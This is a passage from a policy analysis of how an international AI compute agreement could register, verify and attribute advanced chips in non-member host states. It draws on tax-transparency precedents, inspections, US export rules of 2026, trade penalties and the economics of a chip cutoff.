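The proposals focus more on where chips are than on who uses them. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include reports on how the chips are used, and only two would make cloud providers check who their customers are. Without such checks, the register in the Johor case would probably list Speedmatrix but not its customers.

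### Can the authority obtain the records and check them?

Element B.1 corresponds to the tax rule against bank secrecy. A data center operator that has promised its customers confidentiality needs a law that overrides the promise, as banks did, so that it can answer the authority without breaking its contracts.

Checking the answers is harder. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site cited by The Vanguard USA, pointed out that Malaysia's minister did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. An inspector given only a total would have to count every chip to check it, whereas serial numbers allow sampling. If an operator declares 100,000 chips but has secretly shipped 5,000 of them abroad, an inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1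 − 0.95⁶⁰).

On-site inspections work only if the operator can't prepare for them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, makes this point about an American bill on chip smuggling. The bill allows "periodic" on-site audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so a company could hide problems before the auditors arrive. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand when they suspect a violation.

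Sampling from the list also finds only listed chips that are missing, not extra chips in a locked room. To find those, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their designs. Data-center inspectors could look for hidden rooms in the same way.

A government's own chips pose a problem with no close equivalent in tax. A host state has little reason to hide a foreign depositor's account from its own tax office, but it may not want its trade ministry, let alone foreign reviewers, to know what its army's computers do. An agreement could let states report only a total for military sites, but reviewers would have no way to check it.

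### Sending the information on

Tax authorities should answer a request within 90 days, and the draft by Scher and colleagues calls for updates to the register at least as often. A 90-day interval is short enough to track chips, which take weeks to ship and install, but far too long to track how they are used. At the speed assumed earlier, a customer who rented 60,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit on training runs in under five hours.

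Reports on users would therefore help identify who broke the rule afterwards, but would rarely prevent violations. They would also have to include peak use, because a customer who rented 60,000 chips for one day in a 90-day period would average about 670 chips over the period, which looks harmless.

Exchange on request may be easier to start with. Johari said that American authorities could always ask his government if they needed something confirmed, according to The Vanguard USA. The offer is informal and comes from a minister who admits he lacks the records, but such a request would resemble one that French officials might send to Panama.

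Governments have protected similarly sensitive data before. The EU publishes its data center figures only as totals for each member state and for the whole EU, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide by the data center industry association EUDCA. For more sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues point to the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. A compute agreement could likewise show national totals to every party but addresses and customers only to inspectors.

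### Whose account do 100,000 chips count toward?

Suppose state H hosts 100,000 chips and has not joined the agreement. A cloud company from state A owns all the chips and rents 60,000 to users in state B and 40,000 to users in H. A and B are parties to the agreement, and at first each reports only the chips that count toward its own total.

| Attribution rule | Toward A | Toward B | Toward H | Unreported |
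|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Owner | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

A can improve on this without asking H. If A makes its company report every chip the company owns abroad, and which state each customer comes from, nothing goes unreported under any of the three rules. But H has not accepted a limit, so no limit applies to the chips that count toward H, which number 100,000 under the location rule and 40,000 under the user rule.

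The parties also need to use the same counting rule, because otherwise their combined total can be wrong even if each government follows its own rule. Suppose H joins and counts by location, while A counts by owner and B by user. Together they would report 260,000 chips, although only 100,000 exist. If A counted by user while B and H counted by owner, none of them would report any.

The owner rule is easy to avoid, although it looks best in the table. The company from A could sell the chips to a company from H and keep managing them for the same customers. All 100,000 chips would then count toward H. An agreement could include a fallback that counts chips toward the owner's state if it is a party, otherwise toward the user's state if that is a party, and otherwise toward the host state. After the sale, 60,000 would count toward B and 40,000 toward H. The fallback would require reports on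 users as well as owners, which would make the system more expensive.

A user rule has to define the user, and the American export rule of November 2026 shows how complicated that gets. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway, those chips count as Chinese use. So do the chips on which a Japanese company trains a model for a Chinese one. Linked data centers count together, so a customer can't stay under the threshold of about 750 H100s by renting 400 at each of two connected sites.

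Even so, lawyers describe the test differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as also covering entities located in the restricted countries. A German carmaker's office in Shanghai would count under that description but probably not under Katten's. In an agreement among many states, this difference could change how thousands of chips are counted.

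### When the owner's home state can report instead

Country-by-country reporting works similarly to A's order to its company. The parent company files the whole group's report in its home state, so the other jurisdictions do not have to collect anything. The cloud company's line for H might read "100,000 chips, of which 60,000 rented to B and 40,000 to H".

Country-by-country reporting also lets a state, under certain conditions, require a group's local subsidiary to file the report if the parent's state doesn't pass it on. Similarly, if H joined the agreement and A did not, H could require the local operator to report.

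How much H's cooperation matters depends on who owns the chips and what the parties want to know:

- If the owner comes from A, A can get the number of chips without H.
- If the owner comes from H, B can ask its own residents about the 60,000 chips they rent, but only H can order the owner to report the other 40,000.
- If the owner and all the users come from H, the parties have no one to ask except the suppliers.
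- If the parties want to inspect the chips, they need H's consent whoever the owner is.

H could also bar the company's local subsidiary from sending customer names abroad, as bank secrecy laws once did with account data, but the parent company would still know how many chips it had bought.

Home states could cover a large share of the world's chips. Epoch AI traced 78% of the chips in its total to an owning company. If the home states of all those companies joined and required reports, they could count these chips without help from any other host state. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners.

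A tax evader with a foreign account hides it from her own government, so that government depends on the bank's state for information. A government can check a large cloud company based in its own country much more easily, because the company has offices and shareholders there and can be fined for a false report. Pressure on host states would matter most for inspections and for chips that belong to local or obscure companies. This difference from tax might narrow once an agreement set limits on compute, because companies would then have a reason to transfer their chips to others.

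The United States already collects some information of this kind. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but Katten notes that the exporter must then file monthly reports. The US government will therefore have records of chips that American companies receive in Malaysia, regardless of what Malaysia records. The reports cover shipments, so they would not necessarily show where a chip is a year later.

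The Chip Security Act, the bill that Rehman criticised, could help with that. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would require licensed exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they obtain credible information that a chip is in the wrong place or with the wrong user. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it.

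### What reviewers could learn if H refused to help

If H sends no answers and admits no visitors, reviewers could still read its laws, as Global Forum reviewers did with Nicaragua, to see whether any statute requires a chip register or allows the authorities to share one. To judge what happens in practice, they would need outside evidence.

Sales and export records are probably the best source, because so few companies make AI chips. Under the American rule, suppliers are expected to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, and a data center that refuses to tell them may not be able to buy the chips. Reviewers could then learn something about users in H from a supplier in A, if A shared it. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

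But a sales record shows only the buyer the seller knew about. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Companies can also move chips after importing them. Johari said that some had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. An export record would still have placed those chips in Malaysia.

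Company accounts can show whether the numbers are plausible. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, 100,000 of them cost about $3 billion, so a cloud company that reports only $200 million of equipment in H can't own that many there. But accounts often combine several countries into one region, and they don't separate AI chips from buildings and cables. Country-by-country reports give the value of a group's tangible assets in each jurisdiction, but tax authorities hold them in confidence and may generally use them only for tax purposes.

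Satellites would probably detect the 100,000 chips if they were all at one site, which would need about 100 megawatts and a lot of cooling equipment. If H's operators spread them over 100 sites of 1,000 chips, each site could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection rests on a single test in which an image classifier missed all four of the smaller data centers in its sample. A cluster of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Images also can't show who owns the chips, who rents them or whether half the racks are empty. Aircraft and drones would capture more detail, but H can keep them out of its airspace.

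Electricity data could reveal a large, steady load, but H's utilities hold the data and would probably follow their government's instructions. The load might also come from a cryptocurrency mine, which has much the same flat demand as an AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Tom's Hardware considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power consumption alone, even at a known AI data center.

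In future, chips may supply evidence of their own location. Servers in known places could send each chip a signal and estimate its distance from how quickly it responds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method but says it is unclear whether current chips are secure enough for it. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". A congressman who supports the bill said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

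Location signals would have limits even if they worked. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It describes a check that a chip is still within a 50-mile radius. Much of Johor is within 50 miles of Singapore, so such a check might not show which state was the host.

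Evidence from a tax partner, such as Spain's record of unanswered letters, shows how a foreign authority behaved over several years, but only in cases the partner already suspected. Sales records and satellite images can cover places nobody suspected, but they reveal little about how H's authorities behave or who uses the chips. Reviewers could probably estimate how many chips H hosts, but they would mostly have to guess about A.3.

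Testimony from customers is the closest equivalent to Spain's on that point. B can ask its companies which data centers they rent from, and their answers would identify 60,000 of the chips in H. Nobody outside H could give the same evidence about the 40,000 chips that people in H use.

The parties could also start building a record like Spain's. Each quarter, A could send H a list of chip serial numbers from its exporters and ask whether the chips were still in H. H might ignore the requests, but after three years, the period a tax review normally covers, reviewers would have twelve dated requests and any answers from H.

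## What could make a host state outside a compute agreement comply

If reviewers found that state H had ignored twelve requests about its chips, nothing would happen to H until other governments acted on the finding. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes restricting trade with states that fail a review. Scher and colleagues propose withholding chips from states that have not signed the treaty they outline.

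### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, partly on the model of the FATF. A certified state would need laws that meet the international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. These requirements resemble the Global Forum's separate tests of law and practice. In one version of the standards, the state would license every operator of a data center with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would account for the chips they buy, refuse computing power to unlicensed AI companies and report customers who train the most capable models. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not reveal the computers of H's army.

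The pressure would come through trade. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could stop exporting AI chips to those jurisdictions. If a Japanese carmaker trained its driving software in H, which has no certificate, certified states would ban the cars. The carmaker would then move its training elsewhere, and H would lose a customer.

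However, a customs officer can't tell where a car's software was trained by inspecting the car. The carmaker would have to declare it, and somebody would have to audit the declaration. The import rule in the proposal's summary also depends on where a company trained its AI, so a data center that only runs finished models might not be covered.

The scheme's most useful idea is that a state could lose its own certificate if it did not enforce these bans. Under the EU's guidance on listed tax jurisdictions, Malta can choose the penalty that disturbs its business least. Under this scheme, Malta would risk its access to every other certified market if it kept trading with H. Trager and colleagues concede that such a strict agreement would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left.

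A 2022 study found that treaties with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to achieve their aims. Reportedly, 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but it is hard to say whether money laundering fell.

No such AI organization exists. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) was still presenting the scheme, and listed a regulatory "race to the bottom" among the problems it should solve. Harack and Trager worked with Scher on a 2025 report about verification, which a certifier would need before it could fail a jurisdiction.

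### The draft treaty's terms for outsiders

The draft by Scher and colleagues would presume approval for sales of AI chips between parties, and denial for sales of AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders. Ordinary processors made with fairly modern methods could go to outsiders only with authorisation and tracking. An outsider could still rent AI chips located in a party state, where inspectors would monitor their use. According to the commentary on the draft, parties could also withdraw this access and access to finished AI models.

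The agreement's last resort is force. If there is credible evidence that any state, including one outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence, a party could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data center. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

H's failure to file a register would not by itself trigger any of this. But the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, and its main limit is about a third of the computing power used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. H could therefore face attack because one of its tenants trained a model that would have been unremarkable in 2025. A threat that severe is hard to believe, and a host state might reasonably ignore it.

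Some of the terms could also put governments off joining. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so either could veto any change. Other parties could only recommend amendments. To leave, a state would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable every large cluster on its territory. That would make signing close to irreversible for H, which hosts about $3 billion worth of chips.

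### American chip rules in late 2026

The United States already decides, country by country, who may buy advanced AI chips that fall under its export law. This is the position since 19 November 2026, when the Commerce Department's new rule took effect:

| Destination | When an exporter needs a licence |
|---|---|
| About 40 countries, including China | For advanced AI chips generally |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the required reports are filed |
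| United Arab Emirates | Unless only pre-approved companies take part |
| Any country | If the data center will supply more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power to companies from China or another restricted country |

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the figure of about 40, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the exception for the Emirates. Most of the 40 date from October 2023, when the department extended licensing to 43 countries to stop China from obtaining chips through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

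A licence requirement can still allow sales, even to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Washington could presumably also make sales conditional on the host state keeping a chip register.

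Better access to advanced chips could reward a state for complying, and the US Commerce Department came close to offering something similar in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly spared 18 allies, shut out countries under an American arms embargo and put all other states in between, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Officials would have weighed the destination, the amount of computing power and the security terms the buyer accepted, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains. But in May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded it. A government that had changed its laws to get better terms would have lost the reward within four months.

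The new rule does contain a threat against governments. The department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by adding organisations to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review notes that the department can also add countries to the group of five. These powers are the nearest thing to a compute blacklist today, but their purpose is to keep computing power from China, so a host state could fully satisfy Washington without telling anyone else how many chips it has.

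The legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department used to advise that its export regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale also sees signs of a dispute within the government, because the department's announcement stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. Companies might challenge the rule in court, or another administration might drop it.

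Malaysia's trade minister announced the planned law on disclosing chip imports at about the time the rule came out. American pressure may have contributed, but the law would also cover electricity use, which suggests Malaysia had domestic reasons too.

### What a chip cutoff would cost H

Suppose H's 100,000 chips are evenly spread in age and each runs for five years. H then replaces 20,000 chips a year, which costs about $625 million at the 2025 price of an H100. If every supplier refused to sell to H, it would lose 20,000 chips a year and have none left after five years.

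To see whether that would change H's decision, suppose each working chip brings H's economy $1,000 a year in taxes, wages and electricity sales. If H joins the agreement, it can keep buying chips, but customers who came to avoid the rules leave, leaving 30,000 chips idle. H then earns $70 million a year, or $350 million over five years. The table shows what H would earn by staying out, based on the chips it has left at the end of each year.

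| If H stays out | Chips after one year | After three years | After five years | Five-year earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | $500 million |
| Complete cutoff | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0 | $200 million |
| Other suppliers sell it 5,000 a year | 85,000 | 55,000 | 25,000 | $275 million |
| Other suppliers sell it 10,000 a year | 90,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 | $350 million |
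| Complete cutoff, but chips last eight years | 100,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | $440 million |

If H is completely cut off from chips, it earns $150 million more by joining the agreement. If other suppliers provide half the chips it needs, it earns the same either way, and if they provide more than half, it earns more by staying out.

The last row may be the most realistic for the first few years. Operators often replace working chips because newer ones are more efficient. If H's operators could keep theirs for eight years, H would lose no chips in the first three years. Old chips break down more often and use more electricity for the same work, so H would earn somewhat less than the table suggests. But a government facing an election in two years might still see no reason to comply.

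Staying out also becomes more profitable as other states join. If scarcity raised H's earnings to $1,500 per chip, H would earn $300 million under a complete cutoff and still be worse off than if it joined. But if it could get even 5,000 chips a year from other suppliers, it would earn about $412 million and prefer to stay out.

The parties would have a much easier task if they asked only for reports, because fewer customers would leave over a register than over a limit on training. If only 5,000 chips stood idle, H would earn $475 million by joining, more than in any of the cutoff cases. It would earn $500 million by refusing if there were no cutoff, so the parties would still need to apply some pressure, but a leaky embargo could be enough.

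The model leaves out growth, and growth probably makes the threat of a cutoff stronger. New chips are faster than those they replace, so H would fall behind sooner than one would expect from the number of chips alone. A host that plans to expand would also lose more than one that only wants to keep what it has. More than half of Malaysia's approved data center projects have yet to begin operating, and a cutoff would threaten them long before it emptied the data centers already running.

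The United States, where Nvidia is based, and the few other places that make the chips, their memory or the machines used to produce them would have to apply a cutoff. It might cost their companies little, because Nvidia can sell H's 20,000 chips to another buyer if demand exceeds supply. Data center builders and their lenders would lose more, because a delayed licence can hold up a project, reduce its revenue and lower the value of the collateral, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Friendly states can suffer too. Holland & Knight note that the November rule immediately disrupts chip designers based in Israel unless they already have American approval.

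Smuggling, rival suppliers and exemptions could all undermine a cutoff. In the example from the previous section, a cloud company from state A owns all the chips in H. If A exempted its own companies, as the United States does in Malaysia, the cutoff would remove nothing.

### Penalties on customers, finance and payments

H could lose its customers much faster than its chips wear out. Companies from state B rent 60,000 of the chips, and if B forbade them to rent computing power in H, all 60,000 could stand idle as soon as the contracts ended. A complete cutoff of new chips would take three years to remove as many. B's companies would have to find computing power elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price. The cloud company from A would lose rent, and H would lose taxes and electricity sales.

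But the cloud company could serve B's customers from another country and rent the chips in H to companies from states outside the agreement. Some of B's companies may not know where their computing takes place, and B would need the same reports on users that a user-based attribution rule requires. A ban by B also could not affect the 40,000 chips that people in H rent.

B could also refuse public contracts to any cloud company that keeps unregistered chips in H. The company would then have to choose between selling to B's ministries and doing business in H. This would work on a large cloud company with many government customers, but not on a local operator that sells nothing to B. B's taxpayers might pay more if fewer companies bid.

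Public lenders could refuse to finance data centers in H, as the EU keeps its development money out of entities in listed tax jurisdictions. If H's builders had to borrow $3 billion from private banks at an interest rate two percentage points higher, they would pay another $60 million a year, equal to 60% of the $100 million a year that H earns in the model. The penalty would fail if H could finance the buildings itself, as a state with large oil revenues could.

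Tax measures would be the weakest of these penalties. Suppose B refuses to let its companies deduct payments to data centers in H. A company in B may well be billed by the cloud provider's sales office in Ireland, in which case its accounts show no payment to H. The rule would have to depend on where the chips are, and B's tax office has no record of that.

Any of these penalties could exempt operators that report directly, as FATCA did for banks. Even if H's government refused to join, an operator in H could send its own register to the agreement's inspectors and remain free to buy chips and serve B's customers. The American exception for pre-approved companies in the Emirates is similar. The parties would get most of the numbers this way, but they would lose some of their leverage over H's government. If H made reporting illegal, its operators would have a strong reason to lobby for a change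 in the law, as banks did under FATCA.

### Limits in trade law

Trager and colleagues think the trade controls in their scheme are, at first sight, compatible with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), although they note it is debatable whether those rules cover AI at all. The agreements on goods and services allow measures necessary to protect life or health, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. They also let a state take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A third agreement favours technical rules based on international standards, and the proposed organization could write those standards.

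The parties could probably defend a refusal to export chips more easily than a ban on cars, because they could present the refusal as a security measure. The banned cars would be no more dangerous than others, and the ban would depend entirely on how the maker had developed the software. Trager and colleagues say the exceptions "arguably" extend to rules about production methods.

If H challenged the ban, a WTO panel might ask whether it was necessary. The panel would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the ban helped, how much trade it blocked and whether a milder measure would work. H could point out that A can already order its cloud company to report every chip it owns in H. The parties could reply that only H can let inspectors in to check. The parties would therefore have a better case if they used trade bans only against states that refuse inspection, not against states that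 merely fail to file a form.

H could also complain of discrimination if a larger host with the same gaps were treated more leniently. The parties would find it hard to defend an exception like the one the EU made for the United States in tax unless they could give a reason other than size.

### Which side has more leverage

The parties could have an advantage over H that tax authorities never had over a haven. H has to buy new chips every few years, whereas a bank in a secretive jurisdiction needs no regular deliveries. A depositor who lost secrecy in one haven in 2009 could also choose among many others, but chips have few sellers. Scher and colleagues estimate that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the leading factories need, and two or three companies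 dominate the supply of memory.

Data centers are also harder to move than bank deposits, and the largest are hard to hide. H would therefore struggle to conceal a large industry, even if nobody could measure its exact size.

But control over supply belongs to the states where the suppliers are, so the parties' leverage depends on who has joined:

- If both the United States and China are parties, H has almost no legal source of new chips.
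- If the United States and its allies are parties and China is not, H can ask China. Scher and colleagues note that China's own industry already produces some notable AI chips. It may not have many to spare, but it might sell some to H to weaken an agreement that it opposed.
- If the United States stays out, the parties can't stop Nvidia from selling to H. They could ask Taiwan and the Netherlands to refuse to supply Nvidia and its manufacturers, but those governments would be unlikely to risk their relations with Washington. The agreement would also miss the state with the most AI compute.

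The parties might not want to use all their leverage. If the United States cut off a friendly host in the Gulf, it could push that government towards China, and American cloud companies with data centers there would lose money. EU ministers have shown similar restraint towards Türkiye.

Some hosts may also care about more than earnings. The model assumes that H chooses the larger of $200 million and $350 million, but a government that wants chips for its intelligence service or army may accept the loss, as some states did over nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea left and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention all four cases. By analogy, pressure might bring in most host states but fail with the few that have the strongest military reasons to stay out.

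### What the parties could offer

Many hosts might join for a reliable supply of chips. The treaty draft offers one by presuming approval for sales between parties, and Scher and colleagues also suggest security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In return, supplier states would have to give up some of their freedom to refuse sales. In the scheme by Trager and colleagues, certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because governments would still consider other factors. Malaysia could then register every chip in the country and still be refused a licence because of a dispute over Chinese customers.

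H needs about 20,000 replacement chips a year, so suppliers could send each year's chips after inspectors had checked the previous year's against the register. H would get a predictable supply, and the parties would not have to make a new threat each time its reports fell short.

Information might be another reward, as it was for many developing countries that joined automatic exchange. An agreement could give every host that joins a list of the chips exporters have shipped to it, much like the list Malaysia has requested from Washington. The host would learn who was importing the chips, and its own register would be easier to check.

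Smaller states might need staff more than data. Trager and colleagues would let a state hand the technical monitoring of its companies to the international organization but keep the power to punish violations. Such help has a precedent in aviation. After an international safety audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

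A host could also cooperate without becoming a party. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan under the treaty they propose. H could likewise agree to report its chips and admit inspectors without signing. This might suit a government that objects more to the American and Chinese vetoes, or to the terms for leaving, than to the register.
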